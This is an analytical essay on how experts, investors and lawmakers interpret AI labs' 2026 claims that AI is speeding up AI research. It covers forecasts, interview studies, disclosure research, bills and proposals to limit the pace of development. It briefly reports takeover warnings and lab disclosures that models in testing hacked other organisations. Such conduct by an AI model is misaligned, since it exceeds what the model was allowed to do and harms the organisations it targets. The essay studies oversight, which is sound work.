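Experts disagree about the labs' accounts at least as much as newcomers do. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said Anthropic's June post contained "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes him alongside several people who were more certain. Some experts read the 2026 accounts as evidence that a dangerous threshold is near, while others see them as useful but weak data about productivity. A third group sees them as promotion before a stock market listing, and a fourth thinks the idea of self-improvement is confused.

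### Evidence of a threshold

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened the group's forecasts, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They reason that if the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of AI providing that much speedup by November at less than 4%.

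They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

Their argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. If AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, keeps improving at its recent rate, it reaches this level by the end of 2027. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

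The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on overlapping information from inside the labs. Claude assigned the automation levels, and the forecasters warn that researchers' reports may be too optimistic. The forecasters also handled their surprise poorly. When something happens that a model gave a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR wouldn't have been surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast, so someone who trusted the old model in August should probably have settled on a figure below 1.7.

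Others went further, including Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback. He warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

### Useful data about a slow loop

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks AI is improving AI but that friction will keep the process from accelerating out of control. He made this argument in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March, before Anthropic's post.

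He argues that AI agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers balance many goals at once, and a model with a better score isn't always more useful. Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could come up with 300 tasks a day. People will also still decide who gets the computing power, since no company is likely to let an AI system control billions of dollars' worth of it unsupervised.

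Lambert expected progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. One of the AI Futures Project's own forecasts needs only a straight line, so the two views conflict less than they appear to. They differ mainly on research judgement. The forecasters assume it can be extrapolated from its past rise, while Lambert treats it as the bottleneck that remains after everything else has sped up. Anthropic's evidence doesn't settle this, because in its test of choosing the next research step, Claude did better mostly at moments when a researcher had already gone wrong.

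In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) still held this view on 19 September, when several labs were warning about the pace of progress. He attributed much of the alarm to an anxious, competitive culture in San Francisco, but admitted that the labs might have seen "genuinely scary" breakthroughs that weren't public. He would change his mind if AI produced foundational ideas that required imagination. That makes his position easier to test than most, though at first only the labs would know if AI had produced such ideas.

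In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful but isn't "a great leap". His objection is sound against the code figures alone, but weaker against METR's later estimate of how fast the models were improving.

Three days after the June post, a Chinese commentator took a more graduated view. Huxiu's *Anthropic：AI 代码占比超 80%，执行力价格趋近零，人类价值转向判断力* (2026) advises readers to believe that Claude has sped up Anthropic's work, to wait for outside checks before believing the exact multiples, and not to treat full self-improvement as fact. The commentator complains that Anthropic set its own exam and answered it when it produced the multiples. METR has since checked the pace of progress, but not the eightfold figure.

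### What the "self" is

Salvaggio, writing in Tech Policy Press, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. Many copies of a model write code and run experiments, people choose among the results, and the lab trains a new model, so Claude isn't rewriting itself. Each automated step also needs a signal to replace human judgement of what is better, and a signal that works for one step may fail for another. Salvaggio expects that without variety from outside, the loop will behave like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker.

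He supports this with an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, without seeing the papers. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. The agents could build and run experiments but were bad at noticing that an approach had failed and starting again. This is good evidence of friction caused by a weakness in those agents, but it doesn't show that the concept is confused.

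Some researchers in the field share the conceptual complaint. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, argues that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" hide enormous differences in ambition and risk. It proposes classifying systems by what they improve and how far they have closed the self-improvement loop. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) suggests replacing RSI with "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling", a more accurate term but one unlikely to appear in headlines.

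A bad name doesn't make the process safe, though. Good's 1965 argument was about machines designing better machines, and it works equally well if each machine is a different one. Salvaggio's question is useful because answering it requires people to specify which steps AI has taken over, but the answer doesn't establish how fast the series improves.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Experts were split before AI companies published the accounts they now disagree about. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers found them through published papers, conference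 workshops and personal contacts, and kept them anonymous.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because about six in seven of the 182 people invited didn't take part, and those who thought the subject was silly had less reason to spend an hour being interviewed about it.

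*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. Of the 21 people who gave a clear answer, 12 expected existing trends to be enough. Sixteen of the 25 people in the study expressed some doubt about the "recursive" part, meaning that each improvement would speed up the next. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Lambert and the AI Futures Project now have the same dispute.

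(Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories behind some of these comparisons, and one researcher identified the themes alone, so the exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern.)

The participants offered three explanations for the split: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, those who join see models beat expectations firsthand, and the companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. But academics have incentives too. One participant said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while several people at the companies said their leaders encouraged such discussions. Each group may therefore hear less disagreement than exists.

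### What perceived motives do to persuasion

In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave students a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. The speech persuaded more of them when the candidate had a business background, or was addressing the company's supporters, than when an environmentalist gave it to other environmentalists. When a speaker says the opposite of what listeners expect from someone in that position, listeners tend to conclude that the facts required it.

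The same warning can be credible to one reader and worthless to another, depending on what each expected of the company. InvestmentNews' *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* (2026) remarked that it "might seem odd" for a company approaching a trillion-dollar listing to ask whether its industry should stop. The warning surprised investors, who expected a sales pitch. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, was unsurprised and called the June post "a classic of the form" in a New York Times essay quoted by West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026). Someone who expects Anthropic to publish frightening reports would not treat another one as evidence of risk.

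A danger warning doesn't clearly go against a lab's interest. A lab that warns that its AI may soon build its own successor is also advertising how capable that AI is, whereas a bakery that warns of contaminated bread doesn't improve anyone's opinion of the bread. The warning can also hurt the lab, because it invites regulation and gives critics something to quote. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement attacking the company for pursuing what it had warned about. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, as Ingram (2026) notes in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*.

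Admissions that make a lab look less capable are more plausible as statements against interest, because they neither frighten people nor impress investors. Examples include Anthropic's remark that its eightfold code figure overstates productivity and Google DeepMind's October report of no significant speed-up.

Laura Wallace and colleagues showed in experiments published in 2020 that people judge a source's bias separately from its honesty, and that perceived bias lowers credibility even when people consider the source honest. Mollick's mixed verdict on Anthropic fits this finding, since people at a company may sincerely believe what they say and still notice mainly the evidence that suits the company.

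### What disclosing a conflict of interest does

Many news stories about the June post mentioned the coming listing, which in effect disclosed Anthropic's conflict of interest. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how such disclosures affect expert readers. They sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and in who had paid for them. The doctors could tell rigorous trials from poor ones, but when a drug company had paid, they trusted the results less and were less willing to prescribe the drug. This effect was about as large for rigorous trials as for poor ones.

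Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know how they were paid, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers discounted the advice after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. A lab that admits its commercial interest might similarly feel freer to push its case, though nobody has tested this with AI companies.

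### Testing the advertising charge

The timing makes the charge more persuasive. On 1 June, Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and three days later it published its post, while OpenAI was also preparing a filing, the Miami Herald reported. Nolan put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining the self-improvement "hype train", according to Scientific American. Smaller companies were soon raising money on the same theme.

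If the labs' accounts are mainly advertising, several things should follow.

| Prediction | What would count against it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Labs raise the subject when they need investors | They raised it well before | OpenAI did so in December 2025 |
| Staff are less convinced in private | They say the same anonymously | Company researchers took it seriously in the 2025 interviews |
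| Public figures are more impressive than private ones | The private ones are higher | Anthropic's public risk report left out its higher private estimate |
| Outside checks find less than the lab implied | They find as much or more | METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast |
| Labs avoid costly action on their warnings | A lab gives something up | Anthropic kept using its best models for AI research |
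| Interest fades after the listing | Disclosures continue | Two weeks is too short to tell |

The anonymous interviews are the strongest evidence against the charge, because a remark that nobody can trace to a company can't raise its share price. The timing also looks less suspicious given what the companies had said earlier. On 7 May, four weeks before the post, Axios reported that Anthropic had promised to publish more detail on how AI had sped up its work. In the December 2025 post, as Axios describes it, OpenAI had already called self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers didn't share information. These dates rule out a warning invented for the filing, but the company may still have chosen to publicise a long-standing concern at a profitable moment.

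The risk report is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but a lab that wants to reassure regulators might understate its progress anyway. The redactions in METR's assessment also leave room for doubt.

The charge is strongest when judged by the sacrifices a company is willing to make. In June, Jeremy Howard, a well-known AI researcher, proposed a test in a thread quoted by Willison (2026). A lab that has the top model and wants a slowdown should bar itself from using that model for frontier AI research, but let everyone else use it. By definition, the frontier would stop advancing. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself and was pointing out that Anthropic had done the opposite. Anthropic could answer with its argument against pausing on its own, so Howard's test shows only that the company isn't willing to make a large sacrifice by itself, not that it doesn't believe its warning.

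Giansiracusa doubts that the call for a slowdown was genuine and thinks the data show little. Someone could accept either claim without the other, because a company's sincerity does not determine how strong its evidence is.

In *What if Anthropic is Right?*, Siegler (2026) thought that by August the mood had turned so far against the company that many people were certain its positions were purely self-serving. He suggested asking whether those positions might be correct anyway. Motive is still relevant to that question, since a 2017 Cochrane review found that manufacturer-funded drug and device studies were about 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies. Some of that gap may come from choosing which questions to ask and which results to publish, so readers have at least as much reason to suspect selection as fabrication.

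A strong commercial motive can make a lab's announcement that AI is greatly speeding up its research nearly worthless as evidence, but it shouldn't make readers think the claim is less likely than they did before. For example, a reader might start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the claim is true. If the lab would announce it 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it wasn't, the announcement should raise the reader's estimate to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.21), or about 56%. If the lab has so much to gain that it would make the announcement 80% of the time even when the claim wasn't true, the estimate should rise only to about 33%.

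Some readers distrust a company's account of self-improving AI but still take the idea seriously. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) first warns that Anthropic redacted important data and had an interest in showing acceleration before its listing. It then argues that a crude form of self-improvement is already under way, but it bases this on how labs now train their models, so whether the argument is right doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

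## How policymakers receive and use the labs' accounts

Lawmakers have less time than experts to study the labs' accounts, and they can turn their conclusions into laws that bind everyone. Experiments suggest that lawmakers interpret evidence much as other people do.

### Experiments on politicians and officials

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff tested what gets American state legislators to pay attention to AI (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). With the help of an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices, and each office received one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, while others offered expert information with fact sheets, and the rest only described the think tank (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). Each email also emphasised either economic competition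 or ethics. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on a link, signed up for a webinar or attended one.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the plain description, and stories raised it by 34%. That difference is too small to show that stories work better. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about economics. Legislators in states that hadn't yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond.

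The experiment measured attention rather than belief, and legislators' assistants may have done much of the clicking. Still, a lab's carefully measured statistics are probably about as likely to get legislators' attention as a good story about AI going wrong.

Framing also affects politicians once they are paying attention. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' choices about risk depended strongly on how the researchers framed the options. They were also more reluctant than people outside politics to abandon a failing investment, and more inclined to choose whichever policy the researchers labelled the status quo. The status quo result may matter for AI legislation, because a lab can present its voluntary safety framework as existing practice that Congress need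 only write into law.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied how officials respond to uncertain evidence by surveying 162 people at development bank workshops, including government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme, then did so again after seeing study results. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the estimate and confidence interval in those results.

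Someone who handles such evidence correctly moves a fraction k of the way from the old estimate to the new one. If a is the uncertainty of the old estimate and b is the uncertainty of the new one, then k = a²/(a² + b²). Suppose an official thinks AI has made a lab's research 1.2 times as fast, give or take 0.3, and then reads an estimate of 2. If the new estimate is uncertain by 0.3, k is 0.5 and the official should move to 1.6. If it is uncertain by 0.6, k is 0.2 and the official should move to about 1.4.

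Participants paid too little attention to this difference and changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Together, these errors could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% too large and to put a range around that estimate that is 31% too narrow. Researchers made the same errors as officials, but officials started out more confident despite knowing less about the programmes.

If officials treat METR's assessment of Anthropic the same way, they will remember "about twice as fast" and forget the wide range around it. The effect of the bias toward good news is harder to predict here, since officials who hope for growth will welcome rapid AI progress, while others fear losing control of AI. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. Giving the sample size might help officials interpret Anthropic's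 survey of 130 staff, but it wouldn't help much with METR's range, which rests largely on judgement.

*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, a study of what legislators know about the cost of policy proposals, found that their beliefs were inaccurate and biased but improved when they received expert research. Legislators learned about as well as the public did. But for automated AI research, the companies that Congress would be regulating have most of the expertise and nearly all the data.

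### What reached Congress

In June, Jack Clark told Axios that Anthropic wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they started hearing the term in earnest. Some people in Washington probably first saw the term in Axios' *AI+ Government*, a policy newsletter. Its item on Anthropic's June post began with the same unhedged sentence about AI advancing itself as Axios' news story.

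Over the summer, members of Congress reacted more visibly to accidents than to measurements. On 10 August a group of House members asked for immediate hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Their letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) cited announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that models in testing had hacked other organisations. On the same day Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg that "almost every day, there is a new story" about their companies losing control of AI (Sen. Sanders's office, 2026). Both letters relied on labs' disclosures of incidents, which are easy to retell as stories.

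Sanders also arranged a private Senate briefing in September. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, the planned speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, two prominent critics of the labs' direction, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Technology executives had taken part in the Senate's AI forums in 2023. Outside speakers can correct a lab's emphasis, but they usually can't see its data.

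LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems* reports that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked federal agencies to use voluntary testing to evaluate AI that can improve itself without human oversight. His description of this AI is close to Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement, which no system yet meets.

The clearest path from the labs to a bill began in late July, when employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown, as Anthropic had in its June passage on a pause. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*,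 the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, including those of chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists. It was therefore not simply a protest by staff against their bosses, though people often call it an employee letter.

In August George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, responded to the letter by introducing a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026). It concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with the labs. CAISI could sign such an agreement only if the lab promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to develop the model. That could include:

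- any metric of this use that the lab already keeps in the ordinary course of business,
- an estimate of how much AI was used without human review, and
- the method behind that estimate.

CAISI would also have to test how well the model can do AI research autonomously.

Apart from its title, the bill is worded more carefully than most of the labs' posts. It never mentions recursive self-improvement, and its request for the method gives CAISI a way to get the caveats along with the figure. The sponsors' press release is bolder. In it, Whitesides warned of what happens "when you take humans out of the driver's seat", and the release doesn't mention that people still direct and approve the labs' research.

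The bill also has weaknesses. A lab that signs no agreement does not have to disclose anything. And if a lab measures its progress mostly by counting lines of code, CAISI may receive those counts, which measure activity and can be a poor guide to progress.

### What the labs asked for

The labs' requests changed a good deal in three years. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman endorsed licences for some AI models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). That November, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted minimal new burdens on AI at around the current level. It doubted that ordinary regulation could do much about superintelligence, and suggested working closely with governments on matters such as self-improving AI.

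By June 2026 OpenAI was asking for a law. Its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), proposed that companies publicly report how they track progress toward RSI, that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, and that federal law replace state laws on the same risks.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan's (2026) commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the blueprint clause by clause. Khan points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Each lab would also write its own public report and decide what to redact, and the annual audit would check only whether the lab had followed its own framework. Khan proposes that labs file an unredacted copy with a regulator. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that giving a regulator the full text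 matters.

Anthropic proposed something stricter eight days later. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), it wanted mandatory tests for four kinds of risk, including automated research, and the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed. Quartz (2026) adds that fines would depend on a company's global revenue, and that state laws would stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic admitted that its plans for helping society withstand the risks of automated research were "less developed".

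In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown in three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

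In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require labs to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. It would also set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and control the pace of frontier AI as a whole. Under these limits, a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

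### What a definition decides

A loose term matters more in a statute than in a blog post, where it misleads some readers, because a statute's definitions determine which companies the law covers, what they must do and when they have broken it. Congress would end up with very different laws depending on which of the labs' texts it took its definition from.

| Text | What it describes | Is it happening now? |
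|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June post | AI developing its own successor fully autonomously | No |
| OpenAI, June blueprint | AI speeding up AI development | Yes |
| Amodei, September essay | AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI | Yes, it "is starting to happen" |
| Amodei, November essay | "Full" RSI, which speed limits would prevent | No |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Any use of AI to "facilitate or conduct" AI research | Yes, for years |

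In June Anthropic wrote of RSI, "We are not there yet." Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that RSI was starting to happen at Anthropic and across the industry. A legislator who read both would conclude that RSI had begun over the summer. Progress probably had sped up, but Amodei was also using a broader definition of RSI than the June post. His essay cites that post in support without mentioning that the definitions differ.

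If Congress banned RSI under the strict definition, a lab could comply by keeping one employee to approve whatever the AI produced. Under OpenAI's definition, the ban would cover a researcher who uses a coding assistant. Whitesides and Harrigan's bill also uses a broad definition, but that suits a bill that only requires disclosure, because the worst result is unnecessary paperwork.

Labs could still interpret the phrase "without human review" differently. At Anthropic, automated systems screen what the agents do, and people check only some of it. One lab might count all such work as reviewed while another counts hardly any, and CAISI would have to read both labs' methods closely to notice the difference.

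Leaving a definition for later is also risky. American courts usually give an undefined term its ordinary meaning, and "recursive self-improvement" doesn't have one. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Khan cites a 2022 act on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. OpenAI's blueprint leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of its main duties depend on that term. It also leaves CAISI to work out how to measure RSI. Khan worries that Congress could override the state laws and then wait years for the measurements that the federal law needs.

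One way around the problem is to use quantities that accountants and engineers can check. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, did this in a draft for the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that trains one and has revenue above $500 million. The draft's list of definitions has no entry for recursive self-improvement. (In July the two introduced its provisions on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes.)

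These numbers determine who is covered, but not what counts as dangerous automation. The draft also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Under this definition, a lab that uses its best model only in-house to build the next one hasn't deployed it, so any duty that begins with deployment wouldn't apply to the use that matters most for self-improvement. California's SB 53, which is already in force, addresses this gap by requiring large developers to report separately on catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

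### Limiting AI by its perplexity

Amodei's speed limit raises the same difficulty, since someone has to decide when a model is "much stronger". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested a measure when they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the labs could loosen these limits as safety improves, but would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each one.

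The measure is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki had proposed using a week earlier. Stanciuc (2026) covered his proposal in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Labs usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

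OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small error in setting the limit could therefore greatly change what it allows.

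Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's loss figures on 4 December and raised two main objections. First, each lab tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI isn't equivalent to 0.76 at Anthropic. Second, perplexity measures only the first stage of training. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, around 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index because OpenAI gave o1 much more training after that stage. If labs agreed to limit only the loss, they could put their effort into reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

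An outside body could answer the first objection by testing every lab's models on the same secret text. The second is more serious, because better measurement wouldn't capture what perplexity leaves out. Obernolte and Trahan's threshold for computing power handles this better, since it counts reinforcement learning and other later training. Its flaw is that better methods let a lab build a stronger model with the same number of operations.

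Perplexity also has little to do with Altman and Brockman's stated aim of limiting how far AI exceeds people, because a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code involves no comparison with people. The public would see a promise to keep AI "no smarter than people can control" as very different from a promise to keep its loss "no lower than 0.76".

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, often by keeping out new competitors. Sacks had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, and Amodei replied that the company had supported exempting businesses with revenue below $500 million from SB 53 so the law wouldn't burden start-ups.

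That is a good answer for small companies, but it is less convincing for a company about to become large, which would face the tests and audits just as it began to compete with Anthropic. Khan compares such requirements to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier, and thinks their effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

A slowdown could also help whichever lab is ahead when it starts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei proposed to slow it.

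Other parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as capture. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the new rules. A company seeking protection would probably ask for the opposite. OpenAI's blueprint looks more like capture, because it would override state laws, leave CAISI unable to block a release and have the labs help develop the methods for testing their own models. It would also keep companies liable for severe harm, though Khan notes that it states this only as a general principle.

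Sacks's charge is a reason for Congress to get its evidence and definitions from someone other than the labs, but even if correct, it wouldn't show that automated AI research is safe. Khan argues that the government could evaluate the models itself, and that with only about five frontier labs, this might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. For now, the government lacks the access to models, the testing methods and the staff.

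## How labs should describe automated AI research

The government may need years to build its own access to the labs' models and data. Until then, most of what people learn about automated AI research will still originate in the labs' own writing, which the labs could make much harder to misread.

The table lists eight pieces of advice and the kind of support for each. "Experiment" means researchers randomly gave people different versions of a text and the result bears directly on the advice, though none of these experiments used a lab's text. "Analogy" means the support is from correlations, surveys or experiments on something similar. "Judgement" means the advice rests on reasoning alone.

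| Advice | Support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the title no stronger than the finding | Experiment | Ecker and colleagues' headlines about modified food changed what readers of the full article expected |
| Put the main caveat in the same sentence as the figure | Analogy | Sumner and colleagues found caveats in 46% of news stories when the press release had one and 10% when it didn't |
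| Put a progress measure beside every activity measure | Analogy | Accounting rules on "adjusted" profits |
| Put numbers beside probability words | Experiment | Doing so raised the overlap with the official meaning from 32% to 66% in Wintle and colleagues' study |
| Define terms at first use and keep the definitions stable | Judgement | Shulman and colleagues found that definitions didn't make jargon easier to read, which counts slightly against it |
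| State what people still do | Analogy | 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot" |
| State who did the rating | Analogy | Kesselheim and colleagues' doctors trusted drug trials less when a drug company had paid |
| State what result would change the conclusion | Judgement | None |

The advice about titles applies to anything a skimming reader will see. In its June post, Anthropic wrote that its staff didn't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but that many thought it was now roughly as good as code written by people. Further down, it repeated the claim on a line of its own, but left out the disagreement, stated parity as fact, and changed the forecast for Claude's code within the year from "better" to "strictly better".

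The same post shows why a figure and its caveat belong in one sentence. Anthropic had Claude agents study whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. Anthropic said in the next sentence that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A reporter who quotes only the sentence with the figure leaves out these limitations. "On a small-scale problem that people chose, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap" would be safer to quote and is hardly any longer.

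News stories may repeat a press release's reasons for believing a claim, as they do its caveats. Sumner and colleagues also looked for justifications, such as noting that a study had included children from all social backgrounds when earlier ones hadn't. For causal claims, 48% of news stories included a justification when the press release had one, compared with 4% when it didn't. So a lab with good evidence has reason to describe its methods in the main text rather than in a footnote.

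An activity measure is hard to interpret without the lab's own view of how it relates to progress. Anthropic's staff survey gave a fourfold gain in output, and the company estimated that doubling its overall progress this way would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research interpreted that as around a 40-fold acceleration of labour, but guessed that about fivefold would be enough. A fourfold gain is therefore far from enough to double progress by Anthropic's estimate, but nearly enough by Redwood's. A lab that doesn't know how much its researchers' extra output speeds up progress should say so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, did this in November, writing on X that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", as Brinsa reports.

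Labs need to keep their definitions fixed because readers compare one report with the next. In April Anthropic said AI's effect on its progress was "well short of" a lasting doubling, and in August it said "not yet by a factor of 2". Mowshowitz mentions two figures from the company's system cards that autumn, at least 1.5 times and about 1.7 times. The 1.7 describes how much faster capability scores were rising for any reason, while the April statement covered only the part due to AI. A reader who lined up all four would see a steady climb in figures that don't all measure the same thing.

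Labs can explain in one sentence what people still do. OpenAI did this well in September, writing that people choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system. That sentence would have been more useful next to the words "research intern" than a paragraph later. Labs can name the rater in even fewer words. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but readers learn only from the note under the chart that another Claude judged the results. Anthropic could instead write "76%, as judged by Claude".

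A lab can state just as briefly what would change its mind. For example, it might promise to withdraw the claim that progress has sped up if its capability index went back to growing at its old rate for two quarters.

### The eightfold claim, rewritten

Anthropic's best-known figure from June is a good test of the advice. The rewrite below uses only what the company had published by then.

| Part | Anthropic's version | Rewritten version |
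|---|---|---|
| Title | When AI builds itself | Eight times the code, less than twice the pace of progress |
| First sentence with the figure | Engineers "ship 8x as much code per quarter as they did from 2021-2025" | In the second quarter of 2026, our engineers merged on average about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, but we estimated in April that AI was still well short of doubling our pace of progress. |
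| One-line summary | Our progress toward recursive self-improvement, and its implications | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and people direct and review it. Code output is up eightfold since 2024, but by the company's own estimate AI hasn't doubled its pace of progress. |

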